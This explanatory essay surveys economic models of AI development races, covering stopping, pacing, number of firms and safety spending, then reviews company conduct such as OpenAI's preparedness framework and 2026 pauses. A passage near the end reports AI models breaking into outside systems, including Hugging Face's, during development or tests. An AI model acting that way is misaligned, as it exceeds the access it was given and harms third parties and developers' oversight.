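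Distrust is harder to overcome. Suppose each firm thinks its rival may be of a type that never stops, whatever happens. With the payoffs in the table, the outcome depends on how likely the firm thinks it is that its rival is willing to stop:

- Below about 9 per cent, both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- Between about 9 and 17 per cent, two willing firms may both stop at once or race forever, depending on what they expect.
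- Above about 17 per cent, stopping first is better than an endless race. At 50 per cent, the chance that two willing firms race forever is at most 4.4 per cent.

These thresholds are low because racing is nearly self-destructive in the example. If the hazard were 0.6 instead of 1, every equilibrium would end in disaster unless a firm saw at least a 38 per cent chance that its rival was willing to stop.

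Faster detection can make it harder for firms to stop racing when trust is low. With a hazard of 1 and an 8 per cent chance that the rival is willing to stop, two willing firms can both stop at once if the average detection delay is longer than about 2.3 periods, but not if it is between 0.56 and 2.3 periods. When news arrives quickly, a firm loses little by racing until the rival has proved that it will stop, and if both firms wait for proof, neither stops. When the delay falls below 0.56 periods, it is worth stopping first, because a willing rival will follow quickly.

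All these results assume that the danger ends when development does. Fudenberg and Koh also consider a technology that remains dangerous after both firms have stopped. A firm then can't escape the existing risk by stopping, so it considers only how much more risk it would add. Suppose the hazard rises by 0.03 a period and the discount rate is 10 per cent. If the hazard is already 0.02, the firm continues only if development raises its profit by more than 25 per cent a period. If the hazard is already 0.12, a gain of 14 per cent is enough. A higher level of risk can prolong the race because firms already in more danger have less to lose.

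### Pausing while safety catches up

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same economists, lets firms pause and resume. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. Safety, which includes technical knowledge and society's preparedness, improves at a constant speed g, also between 0 and 1, that the firms don't control. There is a hazard only while the more advanced firm's capability exceeds the level of safety, so the hazard continues during a pause until safety catches up.

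Racing means developing at speed 1, and pacing means developing at speed g so that capability never gets ahead of safety. In this model, α is the rate at which a firm's own capability raises its profit, and β is the rate at which its rival's capability lowers that profit.

When both firms advance by one unit, each firm's profit rises at the rate α − β. Racing adds 1 − g more capability per period than pacing, so two racing firms gain (1−g)(α−β) in extra profit growth. In return, they accept the hazard. Joint pacing is at least as profitable as joint racing when

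effective hazard ≥ (1−g)(α−β).

The actual hazard may rise as capability moves further ahead of safety. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same amount. If α = 0.5, β = 0.4 and g = 0.5, the cutoff is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

A single firm gets a larger reward for speed. Suppose it is slightly ahead of a rival that always races, and its capability has just reached the level of safety. It could slow to speed g and stay out of danger until the rival catches up. But because the rival would race regardless, the firm would lose the whole benefit of its extra capability, which is profit growth of (1−g)α. Slowing down is worthwhile only if the effective hazard is above (1−g)α, which is 0.25 in the example.

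These two cutoffs separate three cases. The table gives each firm's payoff in multiples of its current profit, for firms that start at the level of safety and discount the future at 20 per cent a period.

| Effective hazard | Both race | Both pace | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 7.69 | 6.67 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| 0.15 | 4.00 | 6.67 | Both racing and pacing |
| 0.30 | 2.50 | 6.67 | Pacing, but not constant racing |

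At a hazard of 0.03, both firms earn more by racing than by pacing, so they have no reason to agree to slow down. At 0.15, each would earn two-thirds more if both paced, but neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. In an example from the paper, a firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 times its initial profit if it slows until its rival catches up and then races again, compared with 0.3448 times if it never slows. This resembles the fear-of-missing-out race in the two-period model.

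Two firms can sustain pacing with a simple threat. Each paces as long as the other does, and both race forever if either speeds up. A firm that breaks the arrangement gains no lead, because its rival sees the change and matches it immediately. Pacing can therefore last whenever it is at least as profitable for each firm as racing, so the firms don't face a prisoner's dilemma. In the two-period model, by contrast, a firm can't respond to a rival's early release until the rival has won the customers.

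Firms that have already outrun safety have to pause before they can begin pacing, and they remain in danger during the pause. In the example, with a constant hazard of 0.15, a joint pause is worthwhile only if safety can catch up within about 3.4 periods. If catching up would take longer, both firms do better to race, even though they would have preferred pacing if they had started sooner.

Faster progress in safety reduces what firms give up by pacing. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 0.05 to 0.02 and from 0.25 to 0.10. But racing can remain an equilibrium no matter how close g gets to 1 if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily as capability moves ahead of safety.

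### Progress that rivals cannot see

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also considers a case where a firm can build up a hidden lead before it releases a system, which makes the threat to race work less well. Suppose the lag between development and release is two years, and one firm secretly races for those two years while its rival develops at half speed. When the rival finds out, it is behind by a year of full-speed development. It can then race too, but it can't catch up with a firm already developing at maximum speed.

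The next table uses the same example, with one period equal to a year and a constant hazard above the level of safety.

| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing can last |
|---|---|
| 0.06 | 4 months |
| 0.10 | 20 months |
| 0.15 | 3.6 years |
| 0.25 or more | Any lag |

At a hazard of 0.06, pacing is only slightly more profitable than racing, so even a small secret lead makes cheating worthwhile. At 0.25 or more, the danger deters a firm from racing even if nobody would find out. Between 0.05 and 0.25, both firms would prefer to pace jointly, but they cannot if the lag before each observes the other's move is too long. Secrecy restores the prisoner's dilemma that immediate observation removes. An outside evaluator who could see systems before their release would, in effect, shorten the lag.

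This part of the model assumes that a system is harmless until its release, so it doesn't cover disasters caused by a system that its developer is still using internally. The risk of such a disaster might deter some firms from racing in secret.

The time to respond to cheating can also shrink. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies two rival countries that pause AI development while their stock of computing power keeps growing. At the start of the pause, the follower is six months behind and would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. After two years, it would need only 5.7 months, because it could put far more computing power into a secret project. The capability gap stays the same during the pause, but the leader has less time to detect a breach and resume development.

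A shorter response time requires more monitoring. In Gan's example, the necessary monitoring costs more than cooperation is worth after 18.9 months of the pause, when the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this period to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. The example assumes the leader's own opportunity to break away stays fixed at 12 months. If that also shrank, the agreement could fail sooner.

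### How much the contest adds to the danger

A firm may develop AI too fast because it wants profits sooner, wants to beat its rivals, or ignores the danger to them. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much each of these factors contributes in an imagined race between three laboratories. The race begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

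Each of the three laboratories chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for making its AI more capable. It always uses 5 per cent for safety research, which gradually reduces the hazard. The laboratories compete for a commercial prize, and a year's head start multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the prize and the future business of all three.

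When the three laboratories race, each spends half its computing power on capability research, and they finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan compares this with a rule that sets the same research share for every laboratory to maximise their joint payoff. This is the single-owner benchmark with the added constraint that all three move at the same speed. The rule cuts the research share to 0.06 per cent, extends the period to 69 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe to 5.8 per cent. Cutting the share by a factor of more than 800 makes the research take less than four times as long because the laboratories' total computing power doubles every six months.

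Laboratories race because each one gains from finishing earlier but bears only a third of the losses from the danger it adds. Finishing a month earlier is worth 0.25 per cent of a laboratory's expected payoff in earlier profits and 2.5 per cent in a better chance of the prize, or 2.75 per cent in total. The laboratory therefore accepts up to three times that, about 8.3 per cent, in added hazard for each month saved. This hazard is the total over the whole period, not a monthly rate.

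The common rule includes the whole loss. It leaves out the contest because one of the laboratories will win the prize whatever their speed. It therefore allows only 0.25 per cent of added hazard for each month saved. The table shows the results when one or both distortions are absent.

| | Each laboratory counts a third of the loss | Each laboratory counts the whole loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Speed improves the odds of the prize** | | |
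| Added hazard accepted per month saved | 8.3% | 2.75% |
| Duration | 18 months | 37 months |
| Chance of catastrophe | 75% | 33% |
| **Speed does not affect the odds** | | |
| Added hazard accepted per month saved | 0.75% | 0.25% |
| Duration | 55 months | 69 months |
| Chance of catastrophe | 12% | 6% |

The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 6 per cent, a fall of 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first lowers the chance to 12 per cent, which accounts for 91 per cent of that fall. If each laboratory is instead first made to count the whole loss, the chance falls only to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then accounts for the remaining 39 per cent of the fall.

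The order matters because the two distortions multiply each other. A laboratory that counts only a third of the losses will accept three times as much danger for any given gain, including a better chance of the prize. The contest therefore does more harm when laboratories ignore the danger to their rivals. Its share has no single true value, but Gan also reports the average of the two orders, 65 per cent.

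### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's inputs are illustrative judgements, not measurements. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example in *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. Gan estimates how much safety research helps using a figure from the same example, a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe under stricter regulation.

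Gan also assumes that racing laboratories use half their computing power for capability research, and then chooses a contest strong enough to produce that share. The calculation therefore shows how strong a contest would have to be to explain such a fast race, but it is not evidence that real laboratories face one.

These shares depend heavily on the assumed danger. If racing carried a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 per cent, the contest would account for 69 per cent of the gap when removed first and 20 per cent when removed second. The average would be 44 per cent, so the uncounted danger would be the larger cause. Below about 11.8 per cent, the calculation no longer works, because the laboratories would race faster than Gan assumes even without a contest. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, but they don't assume such rapid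 development, which could raise the risk.

The benefit of one laboratory's restraint also depends on how its rivals can respond. If one of Gan's three laboratories adopted the 0.06 per cent share, the other two would cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57 per cent, which is about a quarter of the improvement from the common rule. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of permanent stopping, one firm's stop can lead the other to stop too, because the second firm sees the first stop and reconsiders. Gan's laboratories choose a single speed for the whole period, so they can't make their restraint depend on what others do later.

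Gan finds that the laboratories would slow to the pace of the common rule if each immediately published all its discoveries about capability. No laboratory could get ahead, and faster research by one would increase the danger from all of them equally. In the two-period model, by contrast, publishing a system's weights can start a race, because the first firm to publish keeps more customers. Gan's result requires complete and immediate publication, since delays or private research would restore part of the contest. Foreign rivals could also use the published discoveries.

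### What changes when the disaster is shared

In both the two-period model and *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, competition need not cause a harmful race. When the danger is low enough, early release or racing is also more profitable for the firms together. When the danger is high enough, each firm holds back without an agreement. Between these levels, the outcome can depend on what each firm expects the other to do.

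However, a shared disaster removes the reasons that firms in the two-period model have for letting a rival release first. Firms in the shared-disaster models already know the hazard, so they learn nothing from a rival's release, and a rival's failure ruins them too. These models therefore do not produce the result that Choi and colleagues find, in which there is too little early release. The similarity of the firms' systems also has no special role, since a disaster at one firm ends the other's profits even if their systems have nothing in common.

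Giving more weight to the future strengthens the race in the two-period model with a perfect test, but weakens it in the models of shared disaster, where a firm stands to lose its future profits. In the detection example, raising the discount rate from 10 to 20 per cent cuts the average delay at which endless racing becomes an equilibrium from 15 periods to 7.5. A patient company might therefore release a risky product early to secure its customers, but slow down research that could destroy the whole industry.

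## How the number of firms and spending on safety change the result

The models described so far take the number of firms as given. The firms choose when to release or how fast to develop, but not how much to spend on safety. Real companies enter the market, fail and merge, and spending more on safety leaves them less to spend on speed.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presented the first formal model of an AI race, and it included both the number of competitors and their spending on safety. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and µ (mu) and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

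A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster. All the danger in this model comes from rivalry, because an owner of all the teams would gain nothing by changing which of them won and would choose complete safety.

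Suppose µ is 2, e is 1, and five teams know nobody's capability, not even their own. A team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point. The cut also makes its AI one point more likely to fail, but this matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in five, so it lowers the team's chance of winning safely by 0.2 points. The teams keep cutting until their safety, s, reaches 0.4, where the extra half point of winning chance also adds 0.2 points to the chance of winning safely. Two teams would each win half the time, so the same cut would lower that chance by 0.5 points, and they would choose complete safety. In general, s is µ/(en) or 1, whichever is smaller, where n is the number of teams.

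The table gives the chance of disaster when µ is 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

In every row, five teams are more dangerous than two with the same enmity. But adding teams can make the race safer if teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams then take risks, and with more teams, the winner is less likely to be weak. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

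Knowledge of capabilities also adds to the danger. When every team knows every other team's capability, the size of the lead limits how careful the leader can be. If e is 1 and the leader is 0.3 ahead, it chooses a safety level of 0.3. If it chose 0.5, the second team could win by choosing any level below 0.2, and would do so because even a small chance of success is better than losing. Teams that know no one's capability, not even their own, are always the safest, but when µ and e are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

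This seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which firms hold back more easily when they can see a rival stop and respond. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their safety only once, so they can use information to judge how close the contest is, but not to reward a rival's caution.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, explicitly models how firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends a larger share on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

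A simplified example, with numbers that are not from the paper, shows how this can happen. The first firm to reach AGI gains 1 if the system is safe, and every firm loses 1 if it is not. The chance of catastrophe equals the share of the winner's resources spent on speed. A firm's odds of winning rise with the cube of its spending on speed, so a firm that spends twice as much as its rival is eight times as likely to win.

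| Firms sharing the pool | Share spent on speed, and chance of catastrophe | Expected value of AGI to the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 43% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 53% | −0.06 |
| 5 | 55% | −0.09 |

The danger a firm adds by hurrying matters only if it wins, and it is less likely to win when it has more rivals. With more rivals, it also gains more by hurrying, relative to its own chance of winning, because its rivals hold a larger share of the total chance.

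With more than three firms, even the winner can expect a loss, but all the firms still race. In a race of five, a firm expects a payoff of −0.45. If it dropped out and its resources went to the other four, they would still cause a catastrophe 53 per cent of the time, and its payoff would be lower, at −0.53. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical market size of this kind in their model. In a summary by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. In Tan's model, two states deploy at an expected loss for much the same reason.

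Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but it makes a catastrophe less likely in markets below the critical size and more likely in markets above it. Impatience probably explains the difference. Firms that expect to gain from AGI hurry partly because they dislike waiting, and they have less reason to hurry when plentiful resources make the wait short anyway. Firms that expect to lose have a reason to delay AGI, but that reason weakens if it is coming soon whatever they do. A limit on computing power could therefore make a catastrophe more likely in a market with few firms. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and progress.

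An additional developer doesn't necessarily make the race more dangerous. According to UChicago Harris, a government project that put safety ahead of speed could make private firms more cautious too.

### Why two rivals may be worse than ten

A year earlier, one of the three had reached almost the opposite conclusion about the number of firms. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each player decides how far to loosen the restrictions on a risky technology. Looser restrictions make a player's technology stronger in the contest that follows, but past a threshold that nobody knows in advance, the technology causes a catastrophe for everyone.

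The chance of catastrophe depends only on the player with the fewest restrictions. A more cautious player lowers its own chance of winning without making the world safer, so it loosens its restrictions until they match the others'. All players end up with the same level of restrictions, which depends on the player who values winning most. If the others have no restrictions, a player gains nothing by keeping its own, so having no restrictions is always an equilibrium.

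There may also be safer equilibria. The next table shows the safest one, assuming that every player values winning at a tenth of what it would lose in a catastrophe and that risk rises in proportion to how loose the restrictions are. A player that is 10 per cent stronger than a single rival wins 57 per cent of the time in the first column of results and 95 per cent of the time in the second.

| Players | Strength matters moderately | Strength is nearly decisive |
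|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 40% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 38% |
| 10 | 3.4% | 34% |

At these levels, no player would gain by loosening its restrictions, whether by a little or a lot. Polborn also gives a shorter formula that covers only small changes and understates the risk in large groups. For ten players in the last column, it gives 21 per cent instead of 34.

The danger appears when a second firm enters, then slowly declines as more firms join. A small increase in strength is less likely to put a firm ahead of nine rivals than ahead of one, so each firm has less to gain from recklessness. The harm each firm risks hardly changes, because a catastrophe destroys the firm completely regardless of how many others are destroyed with it.

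This result assumes that new players are no keener to win than the existing ones. If a third player who valued winning twice as much joined the first two, the risk in the first column would rise from 6.7 to 11 per cent instead of falling to 6.1. A market with many developers is more likely to include an unusually reckless one.

### What the disagreement depends on

The results of Gan's model are consistent with those of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, although each new laboratory brings its own computing power instead of taking a share of a fixed pool. With two laboratories, each puts 11 per cent of its computing power into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe is 53 per cent. With three, the figures are 50 and 75 per cent. With four, they are 95 per cent, the most the model allows, and 81 per cent.

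These figures assume that, at any given speed, the industry is equally dangerous however many laboratories it has. When there are more laboratories, each therefore contributes a smaller share of the danger and worries less about its own contribution. Gan also tries assuming that each laboratory adds a fixed amount of danger. The hazard that a laboratory will accept to finish a month sooner then rises from 7.5 per cent with two laboratories to 8.3 per cent with three, but falls to 8.0 per cent with four, so each laboratory may slow down once there are more than three. The total danger still grows in every case that Gan calculates, up to five laboratories, because there are more sources of it.

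The models disagree mainly about how much a firm's own haste costs it when it has more rivals.

| Model | Cost to a firm of its own haste, as rivals are added | Gain from haste, as rivals are added | What each firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues, capabilities unknown | Falls, because haste matters only if the firm wins | Stays the same | Takes more risk |
| Gan, fixed danger for the industry | Falls, because each firm is a smaller part of the danger | Changes little | Speeds up |
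| Gan, fixed danger for each firm | Stays the same | Rises up to three firms, then falls | May slow down after the third |
| Polborn | Changes little, because one reckless firm endangers all | Falls | Takes less risk |

The effect of adding companies depends on which of them could cause a disaster. If the first company to reach some level of AI made the others irrelevant, as in *Racing to the Precipice*, only that company's caution would matter. If any company's system could cause the disaster, regardless of which was ahead, each additional company would be another source of danger but would not reduce what the others would lose from their own mistakes. Today's market, in which several companies sell systems of similar ability, looks more like the second case. That weakens the argument that more rivals make each company more reckless, but it doesn't show that having more companies is safer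 overall.

### When customers pay for safety

In all these models, safety slows a firm down or weakens its product. But customers will often pay for safety. Carmakers advertise crash protection, and many parents pay extra for a safer child seat. If AI customers behave the same way, competition could make firms more careful.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models competing firms that rely on a common provider and finds that they generally invest more in safety than they would if everyone coordinated to maximise the industry's profit. The firms are again taking customers from each other, but by being safer instead of earlier.

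Suppose several firms share a market worth 100, and each firm's share of customers equals its share of total spending on safety. Two firms would spend 25 each. A single owner would spend almost nothing, because safety would only move customers between its own products. Five firms would spend 80 in total but only 16 each, so each firm's customers would get less protection than with two firms. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* similarly warns that competition lowers the profits that pay for safety.

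The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in *AI Governance* (2020) that intense competition pushes developers to cut corners when safety comes at the expense of performance. When challenged with the example of cars, Dafoe agreed that firms will provide whatever safety helps them win customers, but remained concerned about safety that protects the developer or the wider world without making the product more attractive.

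Customers can reward safety only if they can see it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then at OpenAI, compare AI with aviation software in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, because passengers can't check that software for themselves. Waiting to see which systems fail is a poor way for customers to learn about catastrophic or irreversible failures. Even when customers can see a safety feature, they may not buy it. When Ford offered seat belts as a $27 option in 1956, only about 2 per cent of buyers took them.

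The harm must also fall on the people who buy the product. Askell and colleagues mention a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen cars with a possible brake fault, which could have injured pedestrians as well as the cars' owners. With AI, the buyer and the victim can be entirely different people. A court system may buy software that assesses defendants, but the defendants suffer if it is biased. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of people making sexual images of others without their consent.

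Competition should therefore most effectively prevent faults that annoy or injure users often enough for them to notice. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) predicts that competition will produce considerable spending on safety for many kinds of accident, partly because a safer product is often a better one. But the paper argues that leading AI companies neglect research into catastrophes that have not happened yet. Customers cannot easily judge that research, and most of its benefits would go to other people.

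One of Dafoe's critics took the argument further and held that competition makes AI too dangerous only if AI can harm people other than its makers and their customers. Dafoe replied that rivals may also accept more danger to themselves in order to keep up. The two-period model of Choi and colleagues supports Dafoe on this point, because its firms pay the liability themselves and can still end up in a race that makes both poorer.

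Customers are also only part of the reason other industries are safe. Drug companies gain a lot from reaching the market first, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulation, legal liability and customers together penalize them for their failures. AI companies face weaker versions of all three.

### What a merger would change

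If all developers merged, the race between them would end and the merged company could pool its test results. The effect of a smaller merger depends on which firms merge and how many are left. Armstrong and colleagues consider encouraging groups to merge the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams, but their formula shows that some mergers would increase the risk of disaster. Suppose three teams know each other's capabilities, which are 2.0, 1.7 and 1.1, and e is 1. The leader is 0.3 ahead, so the chance of disaster is 70 per cent. If the leader took over the second team and kept its own capability, its lead would grow to 0.9 and the chance of disaster would fall to 10 per cent. If the second and third teams merged instead and reached a capability of 1.9, the lead would shrink to 0.1 and the chance would rise to 90 per cent.

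The models also give opposite results for mergers that leave two firms. In Gan's main version, going from three laboratories to two cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53 per cent. In Polborn's examples, going from three players to two raises it by less than two percentage points. Both models use assumed parameters, so the sizes of these effects are not directly comparable. The possible increase in risk in Polborn's model would matter more if the merger removed a cautious firm and left a reckless one. A merger within one country would also leave foreign rivals in the race.

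A merged company would have less reason to make its products visibly safe, because dissatisfied customers would have fewer alternatives. Askell and colleagues expect that a company able to keep competitors out would still have some market incentive for safety, but a weaker one. It would lose sales if people stopped using AI altogether, and it could also face lawsuits.

A merged company would also continue to ignore most harm to outsiders. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so beyond that point a larger disaster costs it nothing extra. Suppose a merged company worth 100 can earn 3 by taking a 2 per cent risk of a disaster that would bankrupt it and cost everyone else 10,000. Its own expected loss is about 2, so it takes the risk, even though the expected loss to everyone else is 200. Two competing firms worth 50 each would also take the same gamble if each could earn 1.5 from it,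 so the merger would not have made anybody safer.

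## What AI companies have done under competitive pressure

AI release dates are public, but no one can observe when a company would have released its system without rivals. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have never had a single owner whose decisions could serve as a comparison. Release dates alone therefore don't show how much competition mattered, since a company may hurry a release for other reasons or delay one despite strong competition. The most useful evidence comes from the rare cases where the rivalry changed and little else did.

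### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google's handling of chatbots comes closest to a comparison of one company's behavior before and after competitive pressure. Google had a conversational model, LaMDA, by 2021 but did not offer it to the general public as a product. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, less than ten weeks later and opened it to users in March 2023. Siegler (2026) writes in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that Google was unprepared at the start of the race, although it had developed the underlying technology and should have been years ahead.

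This sequence fits the two-period model of Choi and colleagues, in which a firm may prefer to wait if its rival waits but to release if its rival releases. However, Google also learned from ChatGPT that millions of people wanted a chatbot and would put up with its mistakes. A single owner of both companies would have learned the same thing and might also have brought Bard's release forward.

Google also had a profitable business to protect, since people who ask a chatbot their questions see fewer search ads. A single owner of both chatbots would have had the same worry and might have held both back. So ChatGPT almost certainly changed Google's release date, but the dates alone can't show how much of the change came from fear of losing customers and how much from learning that there was demand for chatbots.

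### Shorter tests at OpenAI

Press reports in 2024 and 2025 suggested that OpenAI was spending less time on safety tests. In April 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since the release of GPT-4. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published the same month, gives a reason for faster testing other than competition. OpenAI could now improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up. Experts would still carry out slower, deeper reviews.

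A test's precision, β, does not depend only on its length. If an automated test catches as many faults in a week as people used to catch in several months, the company loses less by testing first, and a race becomes less likely. If the shorter test misses more faults, the company releases with less knowledge than before. The reports describe the time saved but not the faults missed. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 does not settle whether shorter tests miss more, because its testers were looking for the wrong faults more than they were short of time.

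Competition might also explain why OpenAI released models more often. To find out, researchers would have to compare launches with and without a close rival.

### Rules that depend on what rivals do

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires a model with a high level of dangerous capability to have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before its release. But OpenAI may lower its requirements if another developer develops or releases such a model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety".

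OpenAI must confirm that the rival already has such a model, rather than merely fearing that one is coming. But the rival need not have released it, so OpenAI could relax its safeguards and still release first. If two developers both followed the clause, neither could be the first to lower its safeguards, but a developer with no such rule could lead the others to lower theirs. If its safeguards stopped 60 per cent of attempted attacks while everyone else's stopped 95 per cent, the others could all lower theirs to just above 60 per cent. In Polborn's model, too, cautious players loosen their restrictions until they match the least cautious one.

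The condition about overall risk is weaker when several developers apply it separately. Suppose the reckless release creates a 10 per cent chance of a serious attack, and each developer that relaxes its safeguards adds half a percentage point. Each could reasonably call its own addition small, but six developers would together add three points.

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. The clause shows that OpenAI was prepared to change its standards in response to a rival's conduct, but it doesn't show that any release date has moved. OpenAI has to announce any use of the clause, so its use should leave a record. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) bases its case that GPT-6 Astra was ready for release on the model's own safeguards, not on what rivals had done. By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its models were reaching danger levels that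 it had mostly defined in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the world could become less safe.

A firm would reason this way if it expected its rivals to race regardless of what it did. Anthropic's explanation is therefore fairly direct evidence that beliefs about rivals affect what a company will promise. But a company that wanted to escape a burdensome promise for other reasons would probably give the same explanation, because it is the most respectable one available. The commitment covered developing models as well as releasing them, so dropping it may not have brought any release forward.

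### Models that companies held back

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. They received it to help them secure their software. In June the company released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Most customers therefore waited about two months for such a model, and as with Astra, the eventual release had restrictions.

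OpenAI slowed its model development in August 2026. One of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tests suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for the latest models the company meant to release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, a few days before Astra's release.

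OpenAI wrote that the pause brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. The company has an interest in appearing careful, but it could have avoided these losses by continuing as before.

Anthropic's next delay came at an earlier stage of development, pretraining, in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. In the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are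 rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead.

The AI Futures Project estimated how much the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities. Its model gives a median of only two to three days, about 6 per cent of the delay, although the group thinks this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and the company can use the results when training begins.

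Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. The group expects this to have a larger effect, if the company keeps it up while AI rapidly takes over AI research. It would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A short delay in using models for research can matter more than a longer delay in training one of them. Neither measure sets a release date, and Anthropic might make up some of the lost six weeks later in the model's development.

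### Whether restraint contradicts the race model

These delays are consistent with the race model, in which firms race only when a head start is worth enough to cover the expected loss. In the earlier example of a rare but costly failure, both firms wait if the early firm would keep its advantage for only three months. If the danger is great enough, each firm delays regardless of what its rival does, as a single owner would. OpenAI's decision to delay Astra is easy to explain this way, because the company had just raised its own estimate of the danger.

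August 2026 might also have been a waiting equilibrium, in which each company held back because it expected the other to. Siegler compared the moment to a motor race under a caution flag, when nobody may overtake, though he noted that the companies had no formal agreement. But both companies had received similar bad news, so either might have slowed down even if it expected the other to carry on. After OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic reported evidence that its own models had breached outside systems during tests, according to Axios. The two discoveries suggest that dangers arise at rival companies at about the same time, as they would if risk correlation were high.

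A waiting equilibrium of this kind would be hard to recognise from outside, because only internal documents or testimony could show that a company would have released its model if it had expected its rival to release. There is even less sign of companies free-riding on a rival's release. OpenAI and Anthropic attribute their delays to their own tests and security, though a company that was letting a rival take the risk would be unlikely to say so.

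Siegler also lists less flattering motives for holding back. The companies might want to keep smaller rivals out, limit their spending before selling shares to the public, or cope with a shortage of computing power. Such a shortage can make firms that would otherwise race appear restrained. In the earlier example where both firms race, the pre-emption gain is 0.131 and the expected loss from early release is 0.10. Suppose that serving the whole market in the first period also took computing power worth 0.04 to the firm. The expected loss would rise to 0.14, which exceeds the gain, so mutual waiting would become an equilibrium even though neither firm was more worried about safety.

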